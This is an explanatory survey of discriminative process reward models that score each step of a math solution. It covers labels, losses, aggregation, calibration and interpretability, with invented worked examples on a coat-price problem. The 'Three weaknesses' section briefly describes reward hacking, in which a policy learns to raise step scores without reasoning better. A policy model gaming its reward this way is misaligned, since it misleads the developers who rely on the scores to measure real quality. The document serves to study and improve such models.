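# Reward hacking, limited generalisation and weak interpretability of discriminative process reward models

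## What is a discriminative process reward model?

A discriminative process reward model, or step scorer, is a classifier that gives each step of a written solution a score, usually between 0 and 1, without an explanation. A large language model, called the policy, writes the solutions, and a step is one segment of its text, usually a line or a paragraph. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several solutions, to guide a search for a solution, and to train the policy by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy to increase the reward it receives. Most of the research concerns mathematics, where a step is normally either right or wrong and a program can check the final answer.

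Suppose a shop cuts the price of an 80-euro coat by 25% and then adds 10% tax to the reduced price. What does the customer pay? The answer is 66 euros. The solution below and its scores are invented.

| Step | Text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The discount is 25% of 80 euros, which is 20 euros. | 0.97 |
| 2 | The reduced price is 80 − 20 = 60 euros. | 0.95 |
| 3 | The tax is 10% of 80 euros, which is 8 euros. | 0.31 |
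| 4 | The total is 60 + 8 = 68 euros. | 0.42 |
| 5 | The customer pays 68 euros. | 0.38 |

Step 3 is wrong because the tax applies to 60 euros and comes to 6. Step 4 adds its two numbers correctly but uses the wrong result from step 3. The drop from 0.95 to 0.31 shows where the solution went wrong, which a single score for the whole solution could not do.

### How a step scorer works

A language model ordinarily ends in a layer that turns its internal state at each position in a text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To build a step scorer, developers usually replace that layer with a small classifier called a head. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Qwen team at Alibaba did this. The team split each solution at its double line breaks, fitted a head of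 two linear layers that outputs a single number, and took the score at the last token of each step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) still uses the same line-break marker and a two-layer head for most of the scorers it compares.

The score at a marker depends on the problem and on the text up to that point. In the notation of Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, the score of step *t* is

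$$r_t = \sigma\big(f_\theta(x, s_{1:t})\big),$$

where *x* is the problem, $s_{1:t}$ is the solution from its first step to step *t*, and $f_\theta$ is the network with its trained parameters θ. The sigmoid function σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. So the 0.31 in the table is a function of the problem and steps 1 to 3, and no rewriting of step 5 could change it. Nor is it a verdict on the sentence in step 3 taken alone, since "10% of 80 euros is 8 euros" is true and would be the right step in a different problem.

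Some process reward models keep the next-token layer but use it only to score steps. *OpenR* (2024) marks the end of each step with a special token and trains the network to predict a plus or minus sign there. The training loss ignores every other position. The probability of the plus sign is the step's score. The model is still discriminative because it outputs only a number at each marker.

Training needs a label for each step: 1 for right, 0 for wrong. The standard loss is binary cross-entropy, which is small when the score lies close to the label and grows without limit as the scorer becomes confident in the wrong direction. For one solution, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, write it in the form

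$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T'}\sum_{t=1}^{T'}\Big[z_t \log r_t + (1-z_t)\log(1-r_t)\Big],$$

where $z_t$ is the label of step *t* and $T'$ is the position of the first wrong step, or of the last step if the whole solution is right. In the coat example $T'$ is 3 and the labels are 1, 1 and 0. The three terms come to about 0.03, 0.05 and 0.37, for an average of 0.15. Had the scorer given step 3 a score of 0.90, the third term would have been 2.30, and training would have pushed that score down hard.

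Steps 4 and 5 do not appear in the sum. After the first mistake, it is unclear what would make a step "right". Step 4 adds correctly but gives a wrong price, so a careful annotator could defend either label. Zhang and colleagues therefore delete everything after the first wrong step, arguing that its validity no longer matters and that keeping it might confuse the model. An older convention keeps the later steps and marks them all as wrong. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators only for the first major mistake. Their label after each step meant "the steps so far are correct", so every step after that mistake was also labelled incorrect.

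The choice affects how to interpret the scores. A scorer trained only up to the first mistake in each solution has no labels for the text after it, so the 0.42 and 0.38 in the table would be extrapolations.

When labels are fractions, some developers instead minimise the squared difference between score and label. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) criticises the cross-entropy loss for treating each step as a separate classification problem, and describes an alternative, the Process Q-value Model, which trains the network to rank the steps of a solution against one another. Implicit step scorers have no head and compute a step's reward from how much more probable the step is under a trained model than under a reference copy of that model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, class these as discriminative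 too, since they also output only a number.

### Where the labels come from

The most direct way to get step labels is to have people read and mark each step. This is slow and expensive, particularly for problems that few annotators can solve.

The second source is rollouts. A language model completes the solution several times from a given step, and a program checks how many of the completions reach the known answer. With *K* rollouts whose final answers are $a_1, \dots, a_K$ and a correct answer $a^*$, the soft Monte Carlo label, as *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) defines it, is the share that succeed,

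$$\hat{y}_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[a_k = a^*],$$

while the hard label is 1 if at least one rollout succeeds and 0 otherwise. If three of eight completions from step 3 of the coat problem somehow recovered and ended at 66 euros, the soft label would be 0.375 and the hard label 1, so a Monte Carlo label estimates the chance of success from a step onwards.

Finally, a developer can prompt another language model to judge each step of the solution. Zhang and colleagues labelled 860,000 solutions this way with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model. *LeanPRM* (2026) reports that most step labels still come from annotators or rollouts.

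### Outcome models and models that write out a check

An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution. Its labels take almost no effort to produce, because a program can compare final answers with the known correct ones. The labels distinguish it from a process reward model more than the output format does. The outcome model of Uesato and colleagues also produced a score after every step, but it was trained to predict at each step whether the final answer would be correct.

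An outcome model and a process model can judge the same solution differently. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from 256 generated solutions to a question in the Hungarian national school-leaving exam, which asked for the 13th term of a sequence. The outcome model gave 0.84 to a wrong solution and 0.73 to a right one. The process model gave the wrong solution 0.99 for its first step, 0.53 for the second, which contained an addition error, and 0.38 for later steps. Wang, Li and colleagues chose this example to make their point, so it shows what step scores can do but not how often they do it.

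Both kinds of model are learned, unlike a verifiable reward, which a program computes by comparing the final answer with the known one. Much of their appeal is that they do not need a known answer, so they can score solutions to problems that nobody has solved yet.

Generative process reward models write out a check of each step before judging it. On the coat problem, such a model might write that the tax applies to the reduced price, then label the step "incorrect". To turn the text into a score, Lee and colleagues have the model end by answering whether the solution is correct. They divide the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", and average the result over several sampled checks. Liu and colleagues judge generative reward models generally better, but they find that these models need more computing power to run and are harder to train, so they recommend discriminative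 ones when computing power is limited.

### What the scores are for

The simplest use is best-of-N, in which the policy generates N complete solutions and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. Zhang and colleagues used N = 8 in their main tests, and Wang and colleagues used 256. A common variant adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer and returns the answer with the largest total, so an answer reached by many solutions can beat one from a single solution with an unusually high score.

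Guided search uses the scorer earlier, while the solution is still incomplete. In beam search, as *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes it, the policy keeps several partial solutions and writes several candidate next steps for each. The scorer rates the extended solutions, the search keeps the best few, and the cycle repeats. At step 3 of the coat problem, a candidate that took 10% of 60 euros would probably have outscored the one that took 10% of 80, and the search would have dropped the mistaken solution. In *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter policy guided by a step scorer was about as accurate on three mathematics datasets as an unguided policy with 32 billion parameters.

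In reinforcement learning the scores change the policy itself, whereas best-of-N and search only filter its output. Wang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that keeps each update to the model small, and gave a reward at the end of every step. An outcome model usually gives one reward, when the solution is finished. Uesato and colleagues had earlier used a cruder method. Their policy wrote 96 candidates for each step and the step scorer chose one, until the policy reached a final answer or 15 steps had passed. They then trained the policy to imitate the resulting solutions and repeated the cycle. Both methods shift the policy towards whatever the scorer rates highly.

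### From step scores to a solution score

Choosing between whole solutions requires a single score for each, which an aggregation rule computes from the step scores. Suppose a first solution to the coat problem has a rival that is shorter and correct: the reduced price is 75% of 80, or 60 euros; the tax is 6 euros; the customer pays 66 euros. We assign these three steps the invented scores 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93.

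| Rule | Wrong solution, five steps | Correct solution, three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.03 | 2.83 |
| Minimum | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| Last score | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| Product | 0.05 | 0.84 |

Every rule except the sum picks the correct solution. The sum picks the wrong solution because that solution has two more steps, and any step with a positive score adds to the total. Best-of-N therefore rarely uses a plain sum, though the search system in *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* chooses its final answer by a weighted sum. In reinforcement learning, the sum is the natural default because the usual objective is the total reward over all steps.

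The minimum treats a solution as no better than its worst step. The product treats the scores as independent probabilities and multiplies them, so a long solution whose steps are all slightly doubtful also scores lower. Taking the last score discards the others, but that score is computed from the complete text. Earlier work had found the minimum best, but in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) the last score beat both the minimum and the product. The paper attributes this to the scorer's training on soft Monte Carlo labels. Zhang and colleagues likewise found, across several scorers, that the last score worked best after training on rollouts, while the product or minimum worked best after training on labels from people or a judge. However, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) found only a marginal advantage for the last score over the product with its own scorer.

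### The early results

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, made the first comprehensive comparison between supervising steps and supervising answers. They worked on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and had human labels for just 1,560 model-written solutions. Besides wrong answers, they counted how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step. For a policy trained on human-written solutions, the figures were these:

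| How they chose among 96 solutions | Wrong final answer | Wrong step despite right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Step scorer | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Both reward models improved greatly on voting, and the difference between them was small, well within the disagreement among annotators about what counted as a wrong step. The outcome model agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own answer-based labels only 77% of the time. The paper suggests that recognising a correct step may be easier to learn than working out the answer, and warns that this might not carry over to other subjects. It concludes that supervising answers is enough to get right answers, while sound reasoning needs feedback on steps or a reward model that imitates such feedback.

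The following year, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI reported much stronger results for step supervision. They released PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 human labels marking individual solution steps as correct, neutral or incorrect. The problems came from MATH, a set of competition questions considerably harder than those in GSM8K. A step scorer trained on the labels clearly outperformed an outcome model at choosing among solutions, and its choices were correct for 78% of a representative sample of the test problems. Wang and colleagues later suggested that the DeepMind result differed because GSM8K solutions are short, which leaves fewer steps where an outcome model could miss an error.

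Human labels were still expensive, so *Math-Shepherd*, which names both a method and a dataset, replaced annotators with rollouts. Wang and colleagues ran eight rollouts from each step and labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. When they checked the rollout labels for 160 steps by hand, up to 86% matched the human label. They then used their process reward model to select among 256 solutions from the 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. This reached 47.0% accuracy on a 500-problem sample of MATH, compared with 45.3% for an outcome model and 45.4% for majority voting. Using the process reward model as the reward in training raised the accuracy of the smaller Mistral-7B on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% using an outcome model.

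Researchers took this as evidence that step scorers could be trained without human labels. In selection tests on MATH, the rollout-trained scorer beat one trained on PRM800K, but the comparison was uneven because the rollout dataset was four times larger and the PRM800K labels described solutions written by GPT-4, not by the models under test. However, after reinforcement learning had improved Mistral-7B, choosing its MATH solutions by step score alone gave 41.1% accuracy, below the 42.3% from plain majority voting. The researchers thought the scorer was no longer good enough for the model it had helped to train.

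### Three weaknesses

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what its designers wanted to measure, and sometimes while making it worse, as when a student learns which phrases earn marks from a careless examiner. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use, as when a scorer trained on grade-school problems is used to rate olympiad proofs. Calibration is agreement between scores, read as probabilities, and actual outcomes, so if a scorer is well calibrated for correctness, about nine in ten of the steps it scores at 0.9 are correct. A false positive is a wrong step or solution that the scorer rates as right.

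Step scorers have three weaknesses. First, a policy optimised against the scores can learn to raise them without reasoning any better. Second, the scores are less reliable on problems and solutions unlike the training data. Liu and colleagues find this fault in most reward models, especially discriminative ones. Third, it is hard to tell what a score means or what in the text caused it. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that process reward models bring back, for steps, the gameability and opacity that verifiable rewards had removed for answers. Zheng and colleagues still rate process reward models as more interpretable than outcome models, because a low step score at least points to a place in the solution. But the score doesn't explain what is wrong there. Step 3 could have scored 0.31 because the network detected the misapplied tax or only because the wording was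 unfamiliar.

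## Does a step score measure correctness or the chance of success?

The wrong tax step in the coat problem scored 0.31. That number could be the probability that the step is right, the probability that the solution contains no mistake so far, or the probability that the policy will still reach 66 euros. Developers train step scorers on all three kinds of label, and in each case the scorer outputs a number between 0 and 1 at the end of a step. Some designs use a fourth quantity, how much a step changed the chance of success.

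### Four meanings of one number

Let $c_t$ be 1 if step *t* is correct and 0 otherwise, and let π be the policy that continues the solution.

| Meaning | Definition | Labels that teach it |
|---|---|---|
| Step correctness | $\Pr(c_t = 1 \mid x, s_{1:t})$ | People or a judge model mark each step |
| Correctness so far | $\Pr(c_1 = \dots = c_t = 1 \mid x, s_{1:t})$ | People mark the first mistake, and every later step counts as wrong |
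| Chance of success | $q_t^{\pi} = \Pr(\text{right final answer} \mid x, s_{1:t}, \pi)$ | Soft Monte Carlo labels from rollouts of π |
| Progress | $q_t^{\pi} - q_{t-1}^{\pi}$ | Differences between successive success rates |

The first three nearly agree on a correct solution to an easy problem, but they differ after a mistake. Suppose a policy solves the coat problem 90% of the time from scratch and can often correct the tax mistake if it continues from immediately after it. The figures are invented.

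| Step | Correct, given the steps before it? | Correct so far? | Chance of success | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discount is 20 euros | yes | yes | 0.92 | +0.02 |
| 2. Reduced price is 60 euros | yes | yes | 0.95 | +0.03 |
| 3. Tax is 8 euros | no | no | 0.40 | −0.55 |
| 4. Total is 68 euros | yes | no | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| 5. Customer pays 68 euros | yes | no | 0.00 | −0.10 |

The addition in step 4 is correct, but the step still lowers the policy's chance of success by 30 percentage points, because each further line built on the wrong tax makes the policy less likely to correct the error. The progress column sums to −0.90 because the chance of success falls from 0.90 at the start to zero.

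If the training data stop at the first mistake, step correctness and correctness so far coincide, since every earlier step is right. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* builds on this. It treats each score as the probability that a step is right given that the steps before it are, so the probability that the first mistake falls at step *j* is

$$(1 - r_j)\prod_{t<j} r_t.$$

With the coat scores from the previous section, the probability that step 3 is the first mistake is 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.69, or 0.64. Chances of success can't be multiplied this way, because the chance after step 2 already accounts for everything that might go wrong at step 3, so a product would count the same risks repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues say this is why the last score suits scorers trained on rollouts.

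In reinforcement learning, a model that predicts future success from the current position is called a value function, or value model. Zhang and colleagues argue that training process reward models on rollouts implicitly introduces value modelling. A step's correctness is fixed once it is written, but its chance of leading to the answer depends on which model continues from it. Zheng and colleagues class both kinds of model as discriminative process reward models, along with a third kind that rewards the share of the task completed.

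### Eight rollouts from one step

Suppose five of eight rollouts from the wrong tax step still reach the correct answer, 66 euros. The soft label, 0.625, is a reasonable estimate of how often the policy recovers from the mistake, but the hard label is 1, so the wrong step is labelled correct.

In another example, a step in an olympiad problem is correct, but the policy finishes correctly from it only one time in ten. The probability that all eight rollouts fail is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If they all fail, both labels are 0, as they would be for a blunder. A developer who deletes everything after the first zero, as Zhang and colleagues do, also loses the rest of a solution that may be flawless.

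More rollouts reduce only the second error. With 32 of them, the chance that every attempt from the olympiad step fails drops to about 3%. From the tax step, extra rollouts only make it more likely that at least one succeeds. They also take a lot of compute. Ding, Shi and colleagues point out in *SCAN* (2025) that eight rollouts from every step of a ten-step solution come to 80 completions.

Hard labels also change what the score means. Cross-entropy training pushes a score towards the average label of similar partial solutions, and for hard labels from *K* rollouts that average is

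$$1 - (1 - q_t^{\pi})^K,$$

the chance that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds. For the olympiad step this is 0.57. For the tax step, taking 0.625 as the true chance, it is above 0.999. A scorer that learned its labels perfectly would rate the mistake far above the correct step.

A stricter threshold would mislabel even more correct steps on hard problems. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds up to 7/8 and kept the ordinary hard label because performance fell as the threshold rose. Under that label, steps with very few successes still count as correct. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that these steps behave in training like mislabelled wrong steps, because the successes tend to come from later self-correction or other accidents.

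Whether rollouts place the first mistake too early or too late depends on the model that writes them. Ding and colleagues tested four models on 3,400 solutions in which people had marked the first mistake. On problems that a model seldom solved, its rollouts tended to place the mistake too early. The stronger Qwen model placed it too late mainly on problems it usually solved, because it kept correcting the mistake. Rollouts from a better model therefore flag fewer correct steps on hard problems but miss more real mistakes.

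*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compared hard labels from seven completing models with the human labels in PRM800K and found agreement on only 61% to 67% of steps. That is well below the figure of up to 86% from Wang and colleagues' small hand check. Larger models did no better, and the largest, with 32 billion parameters, reached 63%.

Both papers propose corrections that need no human labels. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, a judge model reads each successful rollout and counts it as a failure if it succeeded by revising the step in question. For one completing model this raised agreement with people from 61% to 71%. The scorer then trains in several rounds, and its own score replaces any label that differs from it by more than a set margin. On ProcessBench, a benchmark that asks for the first wrong step in a solution,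 the average result rose from 30.4 to 44.3 with the judge and to 57.4 with the extra rounds. (The measure is F1, here the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with a mistake and accuracy on solutions without one.)

Ding and colleagues instead divide the success rate from a step by the same model's success rate from scratch, capping the result at 1. Suppose a weak model succeeds 50% of the time and a strong one 90%, whether they start from scratch or from a good step. Both models then give the step a label of 1. The division removes much of the effect of the model's general ability, so the label is closer to a measure of progress. This division, together with a rule that applies the softened labels only near the apparent mistake, raised the ProcessBench result from 19.9 to 59.1.

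### Rollouts, judges and people

Zhang and colleagues first trained scorers in the usual way, with rollouts on about 500,000 problems, but none of them chose better among eight solutions than a majority vote did. They then compared the three sources of labels directly. The best-of-8 accuracy below is an average over seven benchmarks, with solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
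|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (*Math-Shepherd* data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Majority voting scored 66.2%, higher than every row in the table. The last three rows rank in opposite order on the two measures. Of these, the rollout-trained scorer was best at picking right answers and worst at finding mistakes. The gaps in best-of-8 accuracy are at most one point, but the gaps on ProcessBench are large.

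The fairest comparison is between the Qwen team's rollouts and the judge, because both labelled the same solutions. The rollout labels gave a higher F1 on the grade-school problems of GSM8K (74.0 against 60.9) but a lower one on the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH (19.8 against 36.1). The arithmetic above predicts this pattern, since rollouts from a correct step rarely all fail on an easy problem but often do on a hard one. The size of the human labels' lead is harder to interpret because their problems and solutions also differ, not just their source.

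The team then combined two of the sources in a consensus filter, which keeps a solution only if the rollouts and the judge place the first mistake at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions survived. A scorer trained on these clearly beat the rollout-trained scorer on ProcessBench and roughly matched the judge-trained one, which had used all the data. Best-of-8 accuracy hardly changed. The filter removes solutions where correctness and the chance of success give different first mistakes, so the remaining labels can be read as measuring either one.

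The team filtered 3 million solutions down to 1.5 million for the scorers it released. Hard and soft labels had performed about equally well before filtering, but hard labels performed much better afterwards. The team attributes this to soft labels giving many correct steps a target below 1. The resulting 7-billion-parameter scorer reached 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% in best-of-8, and beat majority voting on all seven benchmarks.

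### Right answers from wrong steps

A scorer that is better at finding mistakes can be worse at best-of-N, partly because best-of-N counts only final answers, and policies often reach right answers through faulty reasoning. Zhang and colleagues had people check randomly chosen solutions with right answers. A substantial share contained a mistake, and the share grew with the difficulty of the problems. A scorer that correctly marks down such a solution may get a lower best-of-N result.

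ProcessBench contains 521 solutions of this kind. The team measured how often each scorer located the mistake, averaging over four problem sets:

| Scorer | Mistakes located |
|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, trained on *Math-Shepherd* data | 3.8% |
| Qwen 7B, trained on PRM800K | 38.2% |
| Qwen 7B, consensus-filtered data | 53.9% |
| Qwen 72B, consensus-filtered data | 58.1% |

All the other open scorers they tested scored below 50%. The averages are rough because they give GSM8K, with only seven cases, the same weight as Omni-MATH, with 259. Even so, the scorer in the first row almost never flagged a flawed solution when the final answer was right, and its best-of-8 accuracy was within a point of the PRM800K scorer's.

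Zhang and colleagues also looked at where in a solution the lowest score fell. This score decides which solution is chosen under the minimum rule and has the most weight under the product rule. For four open scorers, including the one released with *Math-Shepherd*, the lowest score fell on the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. The share was much smaller for the team's own scorers. They conclude that developers have turned process reward models into something close to outcome reward models by optimising for best-of-N.

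The pattern is real, but its cause is less certain. The team compared finished scorers and did not train the same scorer with and without tuning for best-of-N. An accurate forecast of success would also be lowest at the end of a wrong solution, because the chance of recovery reaches zero only there, as in the last row of the coat table. Training on rollouts could therefore produce the shift without tuning for best-of-N.

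### Scores as probabilities

Whether a scorer is calibrated depends on the event that its scores are supposed to predict: it can be well calibrated for step correctness and badly calibrated for eventual success. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts scores into bins and averages the gap between mean score and observed frequency:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar r_b - \bar p_b\big|,$$

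where bin *b* holds $n_b$ of the *n* steps, $\bar r_b$ is their mean score and $\bar p_b$ is their observed success rate. Here is an invented example with 100 steps.

| Bin | Steps | Mean score | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Middle | 30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| High | 50 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.30, or 0.23. A scorer that gave every step 0.41, the overall success rate, would have an ECE of zero even though it would be useless for telling steps apart. Researchers therefore also report the Brier score, the mean squared difference between score and outcome, which penalises such a scorer.

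*Know What You Don't Know* measured calibration for the chance of success. It tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen scorer on partial solutions by six policies and estimated the true chances with rollouts from the same policies. The problems came from MATH and from AIME, a harder American competition. Four of the policies show the range of ECE, before and after a correction:

| Policy | MATH, before | MATH, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
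|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

Nearly all of the error was overestimation, which the paper describes as worse for weaker policies and harder problems. It was worse on harder problems for most of these policies, but it was worse for weaker policies only on MATH. On AIME, R1-Qwen-7B had the largest ECE, even though it solved more of the problems than any other policy in the study.

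The scorer was trained on Zhang and colleagues' filtered data, where labels stand for correctness, but the study compares its scores with the chance of success. Llama-3.2-1B solves 0.4% of the AIME problems in a single attempt. A perfect judge of correctness would give a sound opening step by that policy a score near 1, and the study would count almost all of that score as error. Part of the measured overconfidence therefore comes from comparing two different quantities, though the score still misleads anyone who reads it as a chance of success. Calibrating a score for correctness may be much easier. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), 100 labels cut the ECE of a prompted judge from 0.073 to 0.011.

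For the correction, the researchers collected the policy's partial solutions to 500 MATH training problems and measured their success rates with rollouts. They then replaced the scorer's output layer with one trained by quantile regression to predict the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate. For the 10% quantile, the training loss penalises an overestimate nine times as heavily as an equal underestimate, so the output becomes a cautious lower bound. Simpler methods that apply the same adjustment to every score helped where a scorer was uniformly overconfident, but generally failed on AIME.

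The corrected AIME figures look better than they are, because a scorer can be well calibrated on a policy that almost never succeeds just by predicting values near zero. With all bins weighted equally, the calibration error for Llama-3.1-8B on AIME was still 0.40 after correction, down from 0.46. Later in the same line of work, *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) fixes a fault in quantile regression, which can give a higher quantile a smaller value than a lower one. The method improves calibration substantially, but only for scorers that already rank solutions reliably.

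### Ranking without calibration

Best-of-N selection depends only on how the scores rank the solutions. If three solutions have true chances of success of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, scores of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90 lead to the same choice. Any score that increases with the true chance ranks the solutions correctly, even if its values are far from the true chances.

That argument applies when each solution has a single score. It also applies when a solution's score is the minimum or the last of its step scores, provided the same distortion affects every step, but not when it is their product. For example, a solution with step scores of 0.9 and 0.5 has a product of 0.45, so it ranks below one with scores of 0.7 and 0.7, whose product is 0.49. If a distortion raises 0.9 to 0.95, 0.7 to 0.71 and 0.5 to 0.60, the order of the steps is unchanged, but the products become 0.57 and 0.50, and the first solution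 ranks higher.

Calibration also matters when a score decides how much computing to spend. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the number of attempts needed for a probability *C* of at least one success is

$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)},$$

rounded up. For *C* = 0.99 this gives 2 attempts at *p* = 0.9, 7 at 0.5 and 44 at 0.1. An overconfident scorer stops far too soon. In *Know What You Don't Know*, the uncorrected scores allotted Llama-3.2-1B about one attempt per MATH problem out of a possible 64, and accuracy was 22.8%, compared with 47.6% for all 64. The corrected scores used 64% of the attempts and reached 46.2%.

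### Different policies, different probabilities

Suppose a strong policy finishes correctly from some step 80% of the time and a weak one 30% of the time. A step scorer sees the problem and the text, not the policy that will continue, so it must give both the same number. If 0.8 is exactly right for the strong policy, it is 0.5 too high for the weak one. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, write the error of a score as

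$$r_t - q_t^{\pi_2} = \big(r_t - q_t^{\pi_1}\big) + \big(q_t^{\pi_1} - q_t^{\pi_2}\big),$$

where $\pi_1$ wrote the rollouts for the training labels and $\pi_2$ is the policy in use. Better training can shrink the first bracket. The second is a fact about the two policies, and no amount of training on $\pi_1$ will remove it. A score for step correctness has no such term, because a step does not become wrong when a weaker model takes over.

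To examine the two parts separately, Qiao and colleagues trained a scorer on rollout labels for problems with images. Its errors centred on zero for new problems from the same sources, labelled by the same rollout procedure. They were substantially larger on a geometry collection held out of training. When a weaker policy with 2 billion parameters wrote the rollouts, the errors shifted towards overestimation even on familiar kinds of problem. Developers usually generate labels with a strong model, so this mismatch tends to raise scores.

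### A reliability estimate beside the score

A standard scorer gives 0.6 whether it has good grounds for the number or is close to guessing. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduce BetaPRM, which outputs a second number for how far to trust the first. For each step it predicts a mean chance of success $\mu_t$ and a concentration $\kappa_t$. Together these define a beta distribution, a curve over the possible values of the true chance, with standard deviation

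$$\sigma_t = \sqrt{\frac{\mu_t(1-\mu_t)}{\kappa_t + 1}}.$$

With a mean of 0.6, a concentration of 4 gives a standard deviation of 0.22, and a concentration of 99 gives 0.05. Training uses the raw count, such as 10 successes in 16 rollouts, instead of the fraction 0.625. The loss is small if the predicted curve makes that count likely, so a confident prediction with the wrong mean gives a larger loss than an uncertain one. An extra penalty discourages high concentration when the mean differs from the observed rate.

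Li and colleagues tested it on four base models and four benchmarks of problems with images. Choosing among 16 solutions by average score, with a deduction for uncertain steps, improved accuracy over a standard scorer by 1.3 to 3.4 points on average, depending on the base model. Detection of wrong steps stayed about the same. A sampling procedure that stops once the leading solution is reliably ahead used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than always generating 16 solutions, and was slightly more accurate.

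Qiao and colleagues retrained BetaPRM for their own comparison. Its average ECE was 0.286, worse than a standard scorer's 0.257, but it was still slightly better at choosing among 16 solutions. Both results can hold because selection depends on the order of the scores. They show that a reliability estimate does not guarantee a calibrated mean. The estimate also describes uncertainty about the policy's chance of success, so a high concentration does not mean that a step is correct.

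Qiao and colleagues' own method trains 20 small scoring heads on one shared network. A second network gives more weight to the heads that best fit rollouts not used to train them, and a final adjustment shifts weight towards the heads with lower scores. Average ECE fell to 0.186, and best-of-16 accuracy rose from 55.0% to 56.5%, compared with 54.3% for majority voting. The final adjustment deliberately lowers the combined score, and its strength is fixed, although the best strength varied between benchmarks.

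### Reward models as value functions

Other work treats a score partway through a text as a forecast and trains it to be accurate. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) starts with reward models that learn from human preferences between whole responses. Training normally uses only the output at the last token, and the earlier outputs are close to noise. When given only the first half of each of two responses, most of the standard models picked the better response at about chance level.

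Nikulkov adds two terms to the training loss. One pulls every intermediate output towards the final score, and the other pulls it towards the output at the next token. Both have the form of standard objectives for training value functions. The ideal output after *k* tokens is then the expected final reward,

$$r(x, y_{0..k}) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y) \mid x, y_{0..k}\big],$$

where *y* is the whole response and $y_{0..k}$ is the part written so far. Half-response accuracy rose to 88.9% for the largest model, with no loss of accuracy on complete responses. The difference between two neighbouring outputs measures what a token contributed, which is the progress meaning applied to single tokens.

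In one of the paper's examples, a list of the first ten Fibonacci numbers has 10 where 8 should be. The score drops sharply at the wrong number, then partly recovers as the later numbers turn out right. A score for correctness so far could not recover after an error. Nikulkov notes that the expectation depends on the policy that writes the continuation and does not measure the intrinsic quality of the text so far. On ProcessBench, which tests for that quality, a version trained on mathematics with only final-answer labels reached 44.9, slightly better than the other methods compared that used no step labels but far below the 73.5 of Zhang and colleagues' scorer of similar size.

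## What in a solution does the score respond to?

Calibration tests compare scores with outcomes, but they cannot show what in the text raised or lowered a score. To find the cause, researchers either edit the input and measure how the score changes, or study the activations, the numbers the network computes between its input and its score.

Suppose a researcher makes two edits to step 3 of the coat problem, the mistaken tax step, with these invented results:

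| Text of step 3 | Score |
|---|---|
| The tax is 10% of 80 euros, which is 8 euros. | 0.31 |
| Tax of 10% on 80 euros comes to 8 euros. | 0.33 |
| The tax is 10% of 60 euros, which is 6 euros. | 0.94 |

The numbers caused the low score, since correcting them raises it while rewording the step hardly changes it. The network might calculate the tax, or it might only check whether the last result, 60, reappears in the next line. Further edits could distinguish these explanations, but each edit tests only an explanation somebody has already thought of. An edit can also produce text unlike anything in the training data, and the score may then change merely because the input is unusual.

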